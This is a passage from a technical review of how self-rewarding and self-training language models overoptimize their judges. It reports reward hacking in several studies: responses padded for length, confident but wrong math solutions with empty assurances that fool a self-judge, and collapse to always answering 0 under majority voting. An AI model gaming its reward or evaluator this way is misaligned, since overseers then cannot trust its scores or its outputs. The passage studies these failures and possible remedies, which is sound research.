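$\alpha$ sets the initial gain and $\beta$ sets the later loss. Neither is the training constant in DPO. The gain from best-of-$n$ peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$ and falls to zero at twice that distance. The gain from reinforcement learning peaks at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$ and falls to zero at about 2.7 times that distance. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-$n$ formula using data up to $n$ = 1,000, and it correctly predicted results up to $n$ = 60,000.

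Larger proxies had a smaller $\beta$, and more training data also helped. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size were hardly better than chance. A penalty on KL divergence had much the same effect as stopping early. The penalty didn't improve the gold score at any given distance, though the researchers warned that this result could depend on their training settings.

Gao and colleagues explained the curve using two versions of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being good when it becomes a target. *Regressional* Goodhart is the selection of errors in the first example above. It makes the gain smaller than expected but can't by itself turn it into a loss, at least when quality and errors follow bell curves. *Extremal* Goodhart, which resembles the word-count example, occurs when optimization produces responses unlike those the proxy was trained on, and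 a feature that used to indicate quality no longer does. They expected this second effect to be the main cause of the fall.

The curve resembles the one for the judge's agreement with people, but it measures the quality of the responses, which rises and then falls while the judge stays frozen. In the Llama experiments, the judge's agreement with people falls while the actor continues to win more comparisons.

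### What later work found

Training in several rounds should help if people supply fresh labels each time. Gao and colleagues calculated that splitting a total distance $d$ into $k$ rounds adds $\beta d \log k$ to the gain, assuming that $\alpha$ and $\beta$ stay constant and distances add up. The gain at the single-round peak is $\beta d$, so four rounds would raise it to about $2.4\,\beta d$. A later simulation, *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025), confirmed that overoptimization shrinks over rounds as the reward models approach the gold standard, although the improvement began to level off after three rounds. Restarting each round from the base model was the most robust choice. Self-rewarding training continues from the latest model and has no fresh labels, so these results give no reason to expect the same benefit there.

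The curve also appears in methods without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement learning formula also fits DPO and similar methods, with quality judged by GPT-4. The formula had half the error of a quadratic in KL divergence, but a quadratic in $d$ fit about as well as the formula. The evidence is therefore stronger for a rise and fall in quality than for the exact formula.

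Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, studied how much optimization a given amount of preference data can support. In their model, the possible responses have independent, normally distributed quality with standard deviation $\sigma$. The gain over a model that knows nothing about quality is at most

$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}$$

where $K$ is the KL divergence, $M$ the number of comparisons and $p$ the share of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt. If $p$ is 1, increasing the data from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises the part of the ceiling that depends on data by only 37%. In experiments with proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, the best achievable gain did grow about as slowly as $\sqrt{\log M}$. A plain $\log M$ fitted nearly as well for the smallest proxy, and slightly better when its labels were noisy.

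This suggests a problem for self-rewarding training, because the human rankings from the seed stage are fixed while the model's distance from its starting point can keep growing. The bound doesn't give a number for a real judge, which has also learned about preferences from other text. It also doesn't imply that quality must fall, because an ideal proxy in this theoretical model scores each response at its expected quality given the comparisons, so further optimization can't reduce average quality. Quality can fall only if the judge is too confident about responses it has little information about.

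Hacking can also begin while the model is still very close to its starting point. In *Better Call Reward* (2026), a study of legal reasoning, accuracy on 84 held-out questions fell from 50% to 33% between steps 15 and 45 of a 476-step run. Over the same steps, the proxy reward rose and the KL divergence stayed below 0.01. On a larger set of 320 questions, accuracy fell by 43 percentage points after training. The model got 141 questions wrong that it had previously answered correctly, and corrected only 4 of its earlier mistakes. Its responses were 86 words longer after training and contained more citations and legal jargon.

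### Whether hacking explains the fall in agreement

*Meta-Rewarding Language Models* presents reward hacking as a hypothesis, arguing in its introduction that if the judge doesn't improve, further training of the actor could soon stop helping or could overfit the judge's scores. The researchers gave this as a reason for training the judge and did not use it to explain the fall in agreement that they later measured. Yuan and colleagues left open whether reward hacking occurs in their loop. They noted that language models had supplied both the training reward and some of the final evaluations, which might call for a deeper analysis.

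The actor's tricks can't directly lower the measured agreement, because every judge ranked the same human-written responses. Hacking could affect it only if training on overrated responses also changed the shared weights so that the judge overrated the same features even more, including in human writing. Neither Llama experiment tested this, but researchers could with the existing human rankings. To check length, for example, they could take the pairs in which people preferred the shorter response and count how often each round's judge preferred the longer one. If a growing preference for length caused the decline, this error should become more common after round 2.

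If the actor were badly exploiting the judge, outside measures of its quality should also stall or fall. Win rates on AlpacaEval 2 kept rising, and a benchmark of harder questions, Arena-Hard, shows no clear decline either:

| Arena-Hard score | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-rewarding | 23.2% | 26.3% | 28.2% | 27.3% |
| Meta-rewarding | 25.1% | 27.4% | 27.6% | 29.1% |

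The original Llama model scored 20.6%. The self-rewarding baseline's drop in round 4 is well within the margin of error of about 2 points. But GPT-4 graded both benchmarks, and an actor that learned to get high scores from one language model may also have learned to get them from another.

### Response length

Response length is the clearest candidate for hacking in self-rewarding training because it is easy to measure and judges are known to favor longer responses. On AlpacaEval prompts, the average response from Yuan and colleagues' model grew by 42% in the first round and 64% in the second.

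| Average length in characters | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B, self-rewarding | 1,092 | 1,552 | 2,552 | – | – |
| Llama 3 8B, self-rewarding | 1,943 | 1,983 | 1,940 | 1,967 | 2,005 |
| Llama 3 8B, meta-rewarding | 1,943 | 1,949 | 2,001 | 2,064 | 2,003 |

A longer answer can be a better one, and the seed model's answers were fairly short, so the growth in length doesn't prove hacking. Yuan and colleagues acknowledged that length might have contributed to their win rates. They also compared responses to 50 prompts themselves, with three votes per pair, without knowing which model had written which. Later models had a larger advantage over the baseline. But people can also favor longer answers, so this check doesn't separate length from quality.

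Longer responses don't explain the fall in the judge's agreement with people. In the Llama 2 experiment, responses more than doubled in length while agreement rose by 3 points. In the self-rewarding baseline with Llama 3, agreement fell by 3.9 points in round 3, when the average response grew by only 27 characters. Longer responses might reduce agreement only after a delay, which the Llama 2 experiment could have missed because it stopped just after its largest increase in length. But a delay can't explain the fall in the Llama 3 baseline, because responses hadn't grown appreciably in any earlier round. The actor could still have exploited another of the judge's preferences, such as a preference for a confident tone.

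Responses also grow longer when the judge is frozen. In *Iterative Length-Regularized Direct Preference Optimization* (2024), Liu, Zhou and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model for three rounds using judgments from a fixed external reward model, Starling-RM-34B. Without a length penalty, the average response grew from 1,376 characters to about 5,600, nearly three times the length of GPT-4's. The model won 57.6% of comparisons with GPT-4 on AlpacaEval 2, but only 45.5% after adjustment for length. Its MT-Bench score fell from 6.59 to 6.41.

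### Two ways of controlling length

The length control in *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* works by choosing different training pairs. A setting $\rho$ between 0 and 1 defines a top tier and a bottom tier of scores:

$$\text{top: } s \ge (1-\rho)S_{\max} + \rho S_{\min}, \qquad \text{bottom: } s \le (1-\rho)S_{\min} + \rho S_{\max}$$

The shortest response in the top tier becomes the preferred one, and the longest in the bottom tier becomes the rejected one. Suppose that $\rho$ is 0.4 and the actor has written five responses, again with invented numbers:

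| Response | Score | Characters | Tier |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4.8 | 2,600 | Top |
| B | 4.5 | 1,700 | Top |
| C | 4.3 | 1,500 | Neither |
| D | 4.0 | 2,400 | Bottom |
| E | 3.8 | 1,200 | Bottom |

The top tier starts at 4.4 and the bottom tier ends at 4.2. Without length control, A would be preferred over E, which is 1,400 characters shorter. With length control, B is preferred over D, which is 700 characters longer. But the score gap also shrinks from 1.0 to 0.5, so the judge is more likely to have ranked the two responses in the wrong order.

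The researchers tested different settings in round 4 of the self-rewarding baseline:

| Setting | Length-adjusted win rate | Raw win rate | Characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\rho$ = 0 (no control) | 34.68% | 36.11% | 2,063 |
| $\rho$ = 0.1 | 35.49% | 35.37% | 2,005 |
| $\rho$ = 0.3 | 35.83% | 31.95% | 1,806 |
| Filter out responses over 2,500 characters | 32.90% | 33.33% | 1,982 |

Higher settings clearly shortened the responses. The paper also concludes that turning the control off hurts the length-adjusted win rate, but the evidence is weak because the gap between the first two rows is only 0.8 points. A win rate on AlpacaEval's 805 prompts has a standard error of about 1.7 points if each prompt counts as a win or a loss. The fall in the raw win rate at $\rho$ = 0.3 suggests that GPT-4 favors length too. For meta-rewarding, the researchers gave lengths at four settings, from 2,212 characters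 at $\rho$ = 0 to 2,003 at $\rho$ = 0.4, but a win rate only for the last.

Length control also can't explain why responses in the self-rewarding baseline stayed short. The paper describes this baseline as having length control, but $\rho$ was 0 in the first three rounds, which turns the control off. The starting model may already have been writing responses of about the length its judge scored highest. The researchers also chose which saved model to use in each round, and they may have avoided versions that wrote very long responses.

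Liu and colleagues left the pairs unchanged and put the penalty in the training objective. From round 2 on, they added 0.02 times the difference in length, in tokens, between the preferred and rejected responses to the term inside $\sigma$ in the DPO loss. If the preferred response is 200 tokens longer, this adds 4, which lowers the pair's loss at the start of training from 0.693 to 0.018 and leaves almost nothing to learn from it. If the preferred response is 200 tokens shorter, the loss starts at 4.018, and the pair has about 55 times as much influence on the update as in the first case. After three rounds with the penalty, responses averaged 2,045 characters, and the length-adjusted win rate was 50.5%, compared with 45.5% without it.

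Controlling length doesn't stop the actor from exploiting other errors. Even with the length penalty, Liu and colleagues' model fell from 72.0% to 65.8% on grade-school math. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* found that a length correction didn't reduce overoptimization and might make it worse.

### Collapse in self-graded math

Rentschler and Roberts (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, trained a self-graded model until it clearly began to exploit its judge. They used Qwen3-4B-Base, a 4-billion-parameter model from Alibaba, and grade-school math problems. The model wrote six solutions to each problem. The same model, with its current weights, read each solution and answered the question "Is the answer correct?" The reward was the logarithm of the probability it gave to "Yes", and training favored solutions that scored above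 the average of the six. The researchers withheld the true answers from the model and used them to measure its real accuracy.

Accuracy rose from about 30% to over 90%, closely tracking a version trained on the true answers. The curves cover six runs. Some of the rise probably came from learning the required format, since answers counted only if a program could find them inside a box.

Rentschler and Roberts then continued training well after accuracy leveled off. The reward kept rising, but accuracy fell sharply. The solutions became formulaic, repeated the final answer excessively and contained empty assurances such as "the only logical conclusion is that this is the correct answer". The researchers compared this to acquiescence bias, the tendency of people answering surveys to agree with whatever they are asked.

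In one example, the model is asked how much more a customer must buy to reach an $18 minimum after ordering $15 worth of food. The correct answer is $3. The model gives the answer as $12 before doing any calculation, then puts the existing order at $18 and computes 18 − 18 + 12 = 12. Despite these errors, the solution has numbered steps and a confident conclusion.

The actor reached about the same accuracy with a live judge as with a frozen copy of the same model. The researchers took this as a sign that training had little effect on the model's ability to evaluate, but they didn't test the judge's accuracy separately. They ran the extended training only with live judges, so it is unclear whether a frozen copy would have delayed the collapse. The actor can hack a judge that doesn't drift, though. With two other frozen judges, SmolLM3 and Gemma 3, the actor's accuracy peaked and then began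 to decline.

The Llama actors showed no such collapse, but those experiments ran for at most four rounds and may have ended before the actor found a way to exploit the judge. They also used open-ended prompts, where an actor could gradually become more persuasive and no one could detect it by checking an answer key.

### An ensemble and a few true answers

Rentschler and Roberts first tried to prevent the collapse by adding judges. They averaged the rewards from the live Qwen model and frozen copies of Llama-3.2-3B, SmolLM3-3B and Mistral Nemo. The reward became smoother, but accuracy still collapsed. The actor found formulaic but wrong solutions that most of the judges approved.

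This failure is striking because the reward averages logarithms, so a single judge that gives "Yes" a very low probability is enough to prevent a high reward. If three judges give "Yes" a probability of 90% and one gives it 1%, the average reward is −1.23, the same as if all four had given it 29%. Adding judges cancels errors that differ between them, but not a weakness they share.

Showing the judge a few true answers worked much better. For some prompts, the researchers put the correct number in the judge's instructions before asking whether the answer was correct. Accuracy remained stable throughout the extended training when they did this for 10% of prompts, and declined only slightly when they did it for 1%.

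One reason that so few answers helped may be the logarithm in the reward. Suppose that without the true answer, the judge gives "Yes" a probability of 90% for an honest, correct solution and 99% for a persuasive, wrong one. With the true answer, it gives 99% and 0.1%. The average rewards are then:

| Prompts with the true answer | Honest, correct solution | Persuasive, wrong solution |
|---|---|---|
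| None | −0.105 | −0.010 |
| 1% | −0.104 | −0.079 |
| 10% | −0.096 | −0.700 |

At 1%, the wrong solution loses most of its advantage, and above about 1.4% the honest solution earns more. If the reward were the probability itself, the break-even point would be about 8%. These numbers are invented, and the actual threshold depends on how firmly the judge rejects wrong answers when it knows the right one. Rentschler and Roberts instead propose that a few verifiable examples anchor the judge's idea of correctness. Their experiment doesn't distinguish between the two explanations.

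The wording of the question also affects which shortcuts earn reward. When the researchers added a question about whether the solution was between 200 and 500 characters long, and gave the judge the measured length, solutions became nearly half as long with no significant loss of accuracy. In another test, they included the true answer in the actor's prompt during training, then replaced it with a random one. Models trained on the true answers or on "Is the answer correct?" often justified the random number. A model trained on whether the reasoning led logically from the question to an answer mostly ignored the random number and got over 80% right. Correct labels didn't prevent this shortcut, because copying the supplied answer had always earned the full reward.

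## Whether the pattern recurs in other self-training methods

Many studies of self-training report an actor that improves and then gets worse, but few test the judge after every round. A decline in the actor's performance is weak evidence of judge drift, because an actor can get worse by exploiting flaws in a judge that hasn't changed. The judge can also decline while the actor improves, as in *Meta-Rewarding Language Models*. It therefore matters whether a study measured the judge's accuracy, the actor's performance, or the accuracy of majority-vote answers.

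### A math judge whose accuracy barely changed

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models*, tested a judge after each of three rounds of self-training in mathematics. Their judge compares possible next steps in a solution instead of scoring a finished response:

1. The actor writes six candidates for the next step.
2. The judge compares every candidate with the other five, and a candidate's score is its number of wins.
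3. The candidates with the most and the fewest wins form a preference pair, and the solution continues from the better one.
4. If all six have the same score, the method drops the previous step and tries again from there.
5. DPO trains the model on the pairs.

Before the first round, the researchers trained Qwen2.5-Math models with 7 and 72 billion parameters on about 4,200 comparisons of steps. For each comparison, a separate reward model had picked a good and a bad step, and OpenAI's o1 had written a verdict and an explanation. The researchers kept a comparison only if o1 gave the same verdict whichever step came first and agreed with the reward model. They set aside another 500 comparisons for testing. They added no judging examples during self-training.

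| Judge | 7B | 72B |
|---|---|---|
| Original model, three examples in the prompt | 57.2% | 73.4% |
| Seed model | 92.8% | 95.6% |
| After round 1 | 91.6% | 95.8% |
| After round 2 | 92.0% | 95.2% |
| After round 3 | 92.2% | 95.6% |

Zhang and colleagues describe a rise, a slight decline and a recovery. They attribute the rise to the judging examples, the decline to training on math solutions, and the recovery to the model's growing mathematical ability. The rise is clear, but the later changes were small, none changing the score by more than six items out of 500. The smaller judge got 464 items right before self-training, then 458, 460 and 461. The larger one got 478, then 479, 476 and 478.

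An accuracy of 93% on 500 items has a standard error of about 1.2 points, or six items, so the largest change is about one standard error. All the judges were tested on the same items, which makes the comparison more sensitive, but probably not enough. A net loss of six items would be significant at the 5% level only if the new judge had gained none. If it had lost seven and gained one, chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven 7% of the time. The larger judge never changed by more than three items between rounds, which can't be significant whichever verdicts changed. Its decline also came a round later than the smaller judge's.

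The meta-rewarding judge lost 3.3 points in round 3. A loss of that size here would be 16 or 17 items, which is about two standard errors of the difference for the smaller model and two and a half for the larger, even if each judge had faced a separate test set. Neither model showed a clear decline, so three rounds of actor training don't always harm a judge that much.

But this test was probably easy. Its pairs contained the best and worst steps from a search, and two models had agreed on all of them. The judge had also learned from examples from the same process, so the test mainly shows how well it retained that training. A judge could get worse at comparing steps of similar quality without getting many more of these pairs wrong.

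The test also contained no steps from the later actors, whose writing had changed. Between the seed model and round 3, the 72-billion-parameter model went from 8.4 steps per solution to 5.5 on MATH, a set of competition math problems, and its average step grew by 58%. The judge's accuracy on these longer steps is unknown.

In the process-based experiments, the actor's average over six math benchmarks rose from 51.3% to 55.7% for the smaller model and from 55.9% to 60.6% for the larger. The baseline was ordinary self-rewarding training, in which the judge scores whole solutions. A 72-billion-parameter model trained this way averaged 57.1% at the start, then 58.7%, 58.5% and 55.8%, which looks like another rise and fall.

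Six problems on two small benchmarks account for the fall in the last round. These benchmarks have only 30 and 40 problems but count as much as the others in the average. The model solved two fewer problems on one and four fewer on the other, while its average on the remaining four benchmarks rose from 69.6% to 69.8%. The 7-billion-parameter baseline showed the opposite pattern, falling in round 1 and then rising twice. The researchers didn't report the judging accuracy of either baseline.

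### A judge trained on labels fixed in advance

In *Self-Taught Evaluators*, Wang, Kulikov and colleagues (2024) trained only a judge, for five rounds. They started with Llama-3-70B-Instruct and about 20,000 reasoning prompts from real users. For each prompt, another model, Mixtral, wrote an ordinary answer. Mixtral then wrote a similar but different prompt and a good answer to it. That second answer served as the worse answer to the original prompt.

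In the egg example, the altered question might be how long to boil an egg for a hard yolk. A well-written answer of twelve minutes would be right for that question but wrong for the original. The label therefore comes from how the researchers built the pair, not from the judge's opinion.

In each round, the current judge generated 15 judgments of every pair, and the researchers kept one whose verdict matched the label. Mixtral supplied the judgments for the first round. Every round trained the original Llama model afresh on the collected judgments, so damage to the weights could not build up.

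| Judge | RewardBench | RewardBench, reasoning only | Human votes on MT-Bench | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original Llama model | 75.4% | 78.5% | 77.8% | 65.5% |
| Round 1 | 83.9% | 82.6% | 79.0% | 68.4% |
| Round 2 | 86.0% | 81.7% | 78.7% | 69.5% |
| Round 3 | 87.5% | 83.9% | 78.9% | 70.8% |
| Round 4 | 87.7% | 82.2% | 77.5% | 71.4% |
| Round 5 | 88.3% | 81.0% | 78.9% | 71.0% |

The overall RewardBench score rose in every round, but two thirds of the gain came in the first. Agreement with human votes on MT-Bench responses barely changed. On HelpSteer2, a collection of responses that people rated, accuracy rose by 5.5 points and leveled off around round 4. Neither test with human labels shows a sustained fall.

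The reasoning score on RewardBench peaked in round 3 and ended 2.9 points below that peak, even though all the training prompts involved reasoning. Without repeated runs, it is hard to tell whether this was a real decline. The overall score improved steadily, so whether the pattern appears to recur depends on which score is used.

The fixed labels show whether the judge's verdict is right, but not whether its reasoning is sound. Even a judge that guessed at random would get the right verdict at least once in 15 attempts on more than 99.99% of pairs, so some of the judgments the researchers kept may contain bad arguments, which could limit how much the judge learns from further rounds.

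Scores also leveled off with human labels. When Wang, Kulikov and colleagues replaced the constructed pairs with HelpSteer2's human-rated ones, the RewardBench scores over four rounds were 85.6%, 86.3%, 87.0% and 87.0%. A plateau therefore doesn't show that a judge has been trained on its own mistakes.

Separate reward models also improved with repeated retraining in the simulation of iterated RLHF described earlier. Like judge-only training, iterated RLHF takes its labels from outside the judge.

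### Actors that got worse in the third round

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Bootstrapping Language Models with DPO Implicit Rewards*, reported a clear decline in the actor. Their method, DICE, uses no written judgment. The score of a response in round $t$ is

$$s_t(y) = \beta \log \frac{p_{t-1}(y)}{p_{t-2}(y)} - \alpha\,|y|$$

where $p_{t-1}$ is the current model, $p_{t-2}$ is the model one round earlier and $|y|$ is the length of the response. Apart from the length penalty, a response scores highly if the latest training made it more probable. In the first round, that training is an earlier stage of DPO on outside preference data.

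For comparison, the researchers had the same models grade their own responses with the rubric of Yuan and colleagues. They ran both methods on an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model and on Zephyr, a 7-billion-parameter model, and reported these length-adjusted win rates on AlpacaEval 2:

| Method and model | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-judging, Llama 3 | 18.20% | 20.30% | 21.80% | 16.86% |
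| Self-judging, Zephyr | 12.69% | 15.36% | 14.14% | 13.95% |
| DICE, Llama 3 | 18.20% | 25.08% | 27.55% | 20.61% |
| DICE, Zephyr | 12.69% | 19.03% | 20.71% | 14.02% |

The standard error is about 1.4 points for a win rate of 20% on AlpacaEval's 805 prompts, and about 2 points for the difference between two such rates. Three of the four falls in round 3 are more than twice that difference's standard error, so they are unlikely to be due to chance in the evaluation. The self-judging Llama model ended below its starting point, though its raw win rate, 19.78%, was still above the original 15.50%.

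Chen, Liu and colleagues suspected that the cause was their reuse of the same prompts in every round, since other studies had used new ones, but they didn't test this. *RemoteZero* (2026), a study of geospatial reasoning, did vary the amount of data. With a fixed set, accuracy on test questions rose from 63.19% after the first round to 71.29% after the sixth, when it was close to leveling off. When the researchers doubled the accumulated data at each stage, accuracy continued to improve. Reusing data therefore seems to have limited the gains in that study, but it didn't make the actor worse.

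The DICE formula suggests another possible cause. If round 1 makes confident answers ten times as probable without changing the others, then with $\beta$ at 0.1 they start round 2 with a scoring advantage of 0.23, whether or not they are correct. Training on those scores can make confident answers even more probable, and the advantage carries over into round 3. The researchers mixed in some of the original preference data, which made up half of the training pairs for Zephyr and a tenth for Llama 3, but this didn't prevent the fall.

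This feedback can't explain the fall in the self-judging Llama model, whose scores came from the rubric. The repeated prompts or the training settings might have caused the fall in both methods. The researchers chose $\beta$ based on first-round results, so it may have been less suitable in later rounds.

The DICE paper tested its scores against an outside judge, GPT-4o, only once, on 500 pairs of Zephyr's first-round responses. The scores agreed with GPT-4o on 69.8% of pairs, compared with 62.4% for a separate reward model trained on the same preference data. The paper did not repeat this test in rounds 2 and 3, so the actor's decline is not evidence that the judge got worse.

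### Preferred and rejected responses that become alike

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Temporal Self-Rewarding Language Models*, offer a different reason why self-rewarding training might stop working. As the actor improves, its worst responses improve too and come to resemble its best ones. For each pair, the direction of the DPO update is

$$\nabla \log p(y_w) - \nabla \log p(y_l)$$

They prove that the size of this difference is at most a constant times the distance between the model's internal representations of the two responses. If those representations are nearly the same, the effects of raising the probability of one response and lowering that of the other almost cancel out.

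In one test, Llama 3.1 8B went through four rounds of ordinary self-rewarding training, and GPT-4o-mini scored the resulting pairs. The score gap between preferred and rejected responses shrank ninefold, while the internal representations of the two became more similar. Because GPT-4o-mini scored every round, the smaller gap can't come from a change in the scorer.

The live judge could still have contributed, because it chose the pairs. Under the bell-curve assumptions used earlier, the preferred response out of seven exceeds the rejected one in quality by about $2.7\,r\,\sigma_q$ on average, where $r$ is the correlation between the judge's scores and quality, and $\sigma_q$ is the spread in quality between responses. If $r$ and $\sigma_q$ both fell to a third of their original values, the gap would shrink to a ninth. GPT-4o-mini also used the five-point rubric, which leaves little room for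 good responses to differ in score. The growing similarity of the representations is good evidence that the responses converged, but it doesn't show how much of the smaller gap this convergence explains.

The actor didn't collapse either. In the table below, "early rejects" is a version of the method that takes the rejected response from the initial model whenever that model's worst response scores lower than the current model's worst.

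| Measure | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, AlpacaEval 2 | 8.73% | 13.29% | 17.00% | 17.54% | 19.92% |
| Early rejects, AlpacaEval 2 | 8.73% | 14.35% | 20.96% | 24.75% | 25.73% |
| Ordinary, Arena-Hard | 6.3% | 6.7% | 7.7% | 9.4% | 8.8% |
| Early rejects, Arena-Hard | 6.3% | 8.1% | 10.2% | 11.4% | 13.4% |

The ordinary model was still improving on AlpacaEval 2 in round 4, and its small decline on Arena-Hard was well within the margin of error. Its MT-Bench score also fell, from 5.74 to 5.66. In any case, a vanishing update would explain a plateau better than a fall, since a model that receives no update doesn't change. Scores might still fall if the optimizer rescales small gradients to steps of normal size, as the widely used Adam method does, because labeling errors could then have more influence on the direction of each step. Wang,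 Wang and colleagues didn't test for this.

Training works better when the rejected responses come from the initial model, which supports the idea that ordinary training suffers because its pairs are too similar. But the judge probably also makes fewer mistakes on these pairs, because the initial model's responses are easier to tell apart from the current model's best ones. The improvement could come from a stronger training signal, more accurate labels or both. Human rankings of the pairs from each round would help to separate these two effects.

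Self-judging appears to have offered no particular advantage over a frozen outside judge. Self-rewarding training performed about as well when the judge was the 6-billion-parameter version of Auto-J, a separate judge model, and better when it was the 13-billion-parameter version. These results come from the best round of each run, so they show how good the actor became but not how long it kept improving.

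### Majority votes as labels

In mathematics, a model can produce labels without judging any solution. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) had Qwen2.5-Math-7B write 32 solutions to each problem and treated the most common final answer as correct. A solution earned a reward of 1 if it had that answer and 0 otherwise. Training updated the model after every 16 problems, so the labels kept changing.

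At first, this worked about as well as training on the true answers. But when the model trained on DAPO, a set of about 17,000 competition problems, its accuracy on separate test problems peaked after 400 to 600 updates and then collapsed. At the same time, the average reward and the KL divergence from the original model jumped. The collapsed model wrote nearly random text followed by the same final answer to almost every problem. Training on the true answers did not cause a collapse.

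At 16 problems per update, the model had seen fewer than 10,000 of the DAPO problems when its accuracy peaked. Its accuracy therefore began to fall before it had gone through the set once, so a self-training loop can fail without reusing prompts. On MATH, which is easier, accuracy collapsed only after more than two passes through the data.

*Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves that a majority-vote reward drives a model towards its own most likely answer, whether that answer is right or wrong. But if each problem converged separately, accuracy would level off. Suppose that a model solves three problems correctly 50%, 60% and 20% of the time, and that the correct answer is the most common one only for the first two. Its average accuracy is 43%, and two of its three majority votes are right. Once it always gives the majority answer, its accuracy is 67%, and the same two majority votes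 are right.

A collapse requires a habit that spreads from one problem to another, such as always answering 0. If the most common answer to a hard problem appears in 30% of solutions, the average reward is 0.3. Always answering 0 raises the average to 1, because all the solutions agree. On an easy problem where 90% of solutions agree, the same habit raises the average by only 0.1.

The results fit this reasoning. Shafayat and colleagues trained another model on the one-third of DAPO problems with the most agreement, and it kept improving over three passes through the data. They also trained on a test of 30 problems. On nearly every problem, the model came to give the same answer each time, but its accuracy stayed high. They suggest that a small set soon stops producing useful updates, while a steady supply of new problems encourages the model to find one answer that earns reward on all of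 them.

A model can learn this habit without losing the ability to solve the problems. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) gives two examples from a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on science questions with majority voting for 846 steps. In one, the model correctly calculates that a solution needs 68.4 grams of sucrose, then gives 0 as its final answer. All its other attempts at the question also end in 0, so the answer receives the full reward.

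Shafayat and colleagues also compared live labels with frozen ones. They had the original model vote once on every problem, then trained on those answers without updating them. Performance was similar to the peak reached with live labels, and training remained stable. This is better evidence that updating the labels caused the collapse than the Llama experiments provide, because those had no frozen judge for comparison.

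An actor can still exploit a frozen judge, as in Rentschler and Roberts's experiments. Frozen labels protect against this because the actor earns reward only by giving one particular answer, so a more persuasive explanation doesn't help. This protection is harder to provide for open-ended prompts, where many different responses can be good.

The comparison with judge drift is also imperfect because a majority vote consists of the actor's own answers. When most of those answers become 0, the label becomes 0 too. A model that writes judgments might still recognize good responses after the actor has stopped writing them, or lose that ability while the actor improves.

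### How accurate the voted labels remain

*Co-rewarding* (2025) tracked the accuracy of majority votes while three Qwen models trained on MATH. When majority voting was the only reward, this accuracy fell sharply in all three models. It stayed stable with the paper's own method, which also uses rephrased versions of the problems. Because the votes serve as training labels, their accuracy is closer to a measure of the judge than the actor's test scores are.

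In *Easy Samples Are All You Need* (2026), the model's own labels instead became more accurate over three rounds, and it answered the unlabeled problems more consistently. The method combines those labels with a small share of problems that come with true answers. The true answers may have helped, as may the small number of rounds.

Some methods also change the questions. In R-Zero, a baseline in *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision* (2025), the model writes its own questions and answers. *J-Zero* (2026) adds a judge and rewards the question writer partly for questions whose answers score poorly. This encourages harder questions, but it might also reward questions on which the judge underrates good answers.

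If the questions change between rounds, a fall in label accuracy could reflect harder questions or worse judgment. In *AERO* (2026), the accuracy of majority votes by Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct declined over five rounds, ending at 35.06%. Labels from the study's own correction method also became less accurate, but remained well ahead. *AERO* attributes both declines to increasingly difficult questions. This is plausible, but showing it would require the model from each round to answer the same questions.

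These results don't give a general rule for when a model can safely learn from its own votes. According to *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, the conditions under which training without labels works were still unsettled in October 2026.

### Rounds of different sizes

In the table, "test labels" means the standard the researchers used for checking, which may differ from the labels used in training.

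| Method and model | Rounds | Test labels | What was tested | Course |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Process-based self-rewarding, Qwen2.5-Math 7B and 72B | 3 | Two other models | Judge | Flat |
| Judge-only training, Llama 3 70B | 5 | People | Judge | Flat on MT-Bench, rise and plateau on HelpSteer2 |
| Self-judging, Llama 3 8B | 3 | GPT-4 Turbo | Actor | Peak in round 2, then a clear fall |
| Self-judging, Zephyr 7B | 3 | GPT-4 Turbo | Actor | Peak in round 1, then a slight decline |
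| DICE, Llama 3 8B and Zephyr 7B | 3 | GPT-4 Turbo | Actor | Peak in round 2, then a clear fall |
| Self-rewarding, Llama 3.1 8B | 4 | GPT-4o | Actor | Rise on AlpacaEval 2, slight dip at the end on two other tests |
| RemoteZero | 6 | Reference answers | Actor | Rise, close to a plateau |
| Majority voting on DAPO, Qwen2.5-Math 7B | Continuous | Answer keys | Actor | Peak after 400–600 updates, then collapse |
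| Majority voting on MATH, three Qwen models | Continuous | Answer keys | Voted labels | Sharp fall |
| Majority voting in AERO, Qwen2.5 7B | 5 | Reference answers | Voted labels | Fall, while questions became harder |
| Easy-sample training | 3 | Reference answers | Voted labels | Steady rise |

Three of these series peak in round 2, but rounds differ greatly in size. DICE trained on 9,600 pairs in every round. The process-based method used 400 questions in its first round, 800 in its second and 1,200 in its third, although each question could produce several pairs. One method's second round may therefore involve much more training than another's, so the peaks may have different causes.

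KL divergence from the seed model would be a better scale for comparing the curves, as in the work on overoptimization by Gao and colleagues. If the process-based models had moved only a short distance from their seed, their judges' flat accuracy would be little evidence of what happens with longer training. If they had moved as far as the meta-rewarding model did by round 3, the flat accuracy would be stronger evidence that a self-trained judge can remain accurate.

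## What keeps a judge accurate over many rounds

Trying a remedy for judge drift also tests an explanation of what causes it. If overconfident training on doubtful pairs causes the decline, training less confidently should prevent it. If actor training damages the judge, retraining the judge between rounds should repair it. But most published tests measured the actor, so they give only indirect evidence of whether the judge stayed accurate.

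### Consistency regularization

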